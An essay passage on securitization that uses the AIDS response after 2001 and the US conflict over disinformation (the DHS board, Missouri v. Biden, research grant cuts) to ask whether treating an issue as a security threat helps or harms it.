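Money and attention followed. Annual spending on AIDS in poor and middle-income countries rose from less than $2 billion in 2001 to about $10 billion in 2007. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria started work in 2002. A year later, President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, a $15 billion American programme that has helped save millions of lives.

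It is hard to say how much of this the Security Council caused. Activists had campaigned for treatment for years, and in 2001 an Indian company offered a year's supply of generic drugs for about $350, compared with the usual price of over $10,000. Bush described PEPFAR in humanitarian rather than security terms, calling it "a work of mercy". But the Council's attention probably helped persuade governments that AIDS was more than a matter for health ministries.

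In 2006 the political scientist Stefan Elbe warned that describing AIDS as a security threat might shift work on the disease toward armies and intelligence services, which could override the rights of people with HIV. He also warned that soldiers and elites might get treatment first. Many armies tested recruits and rejected those with the virus, which added to the stigma, and in 2008 a South African court struck down such a ban. However, the American armed forces had been testing recruits since 1985, so the Security Council did not start the practice. The predicted collapse of armies and states mostly didn't happen, and later researchers found little evidence that AIDS had caused wars.

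Deudney's worry about short-lived urgency looks only partly right here, because donors' spending on AIDS grew for most of a decade before it levelled off. But governments could buy AIDS drugs and count the patients who took them. A government that suddenly had $10 billion for public reasoning would find it much harder to know what to buy.

### The American conflict over disinformation

In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which CNN (2022) reported was meant to coordinate the department's work on disinformation aimed at Americans and their infrastructure. The department halted the board within weeks, after fierce attacks on it and on the expert who was to lead it, and abolished it in August. In securitization theory, this was roughly a move that failed because the audience rejected it.

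The board's defenders say it was a small working group destroyed by false claims about it. The Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation* makes that point in its title. A review led by officials from earlier Republican and Democratic administrations concluded that the department didn't need a separate board but still had to deal with disinformation that threatened national security.

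Critics of the Department of Homeland Security's disinformation board thought a security agency should not judge political speech. They included civil liberties advocates and some current and former officials as well as conservatives, according to AllSides' *DHS Folds Disinformation Board After Criticism Over Threat to Free Speech* (2022). Grassley and Hawley (2022), two Republican senators, wrote that leaked documents showed a much larger role for the board than the homeland security secretary had described to Congress. The senators' and the secretary's accounts could both be partly true, since a board with no power to delete anything can still pressure companies that have that power.

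Missouri and Louisiana had meanwhile sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. An appeals court found that some officials had probably violated the First Amendment, but it cut most of a lower court's order against them. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether officials had violated anyone's rights. The Louisiana Attorney General stresses that three dissenting justices saw a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". Masnick (2026), in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, replies that most of the officials' contacts with the companies were normal and that the trial judge had misquoted evidence.

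The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026, and three agencies agreed not to coerce platforms into removing protected speech. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026) describes the ban as permanent, but Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* says it lasts ten years, covers only the plaintiffs' accounts and includes no admission of wrongdoing. An official at the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), announcing another settlement in May, said the proper answer to speech one doesn't like was "more speech".

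By then the government had also stopped paying for much of the research. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation said it would no longer prioritise work on misinformation that could "infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans (The New York Times, 2025). Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reported that the first cancellations covered about 430 grants worth $328 million. Nearly two dozen concerned disinformation, election security and related subjects. Many of the others were meant to improve science education for underserved students, so hostility to disinformation research explains only part of the cuts.

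MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, welcomed the cuts and ridiculed the New York Times for writing that there was no evidence the research had led to censorship. The critics' best example comes from the 2020 election, when researchers at Stanford and other institutions reported misleading posts to social media companies, which labelled, removed or restricted about a third of them. The researchers answer that the companies were applying their own rules and that reporting a post is itself free speech. That seems a reasonable defence of the reporting, but it understandably did not reassure people whose posts disappeared. Cancelling research that only measures how false claims spread is much harder to justify.

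Disinformation researchers also faced a lawsuit that accused them of censorship. A judge dismissed it in July 2026, after three years, but Masnick argues that it had already silenced people by then.

*Documenting the Trump administration assault on public health research* (Salmon, 2026) reports on a study of a neighbouring field by the campaign group #DefendResearch and a consultancy. The study found that the administration had disrupted almost 6,000 National Institutes of Health grants, worth nearly $15 billion. The agency later restored many of them after legal and other challenges. The study also found that officials had altered records and collected less data, and that researchers had begun to change their behaviour because they expected punishment.

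The two sides disagree about which government did more damage to public reasoning, but both have seen an administration they distrust take over the same agencies. If the Disinformation Governance Board had survived, the officials who created it would have had to hand it over to the Trump administration in January 2025.
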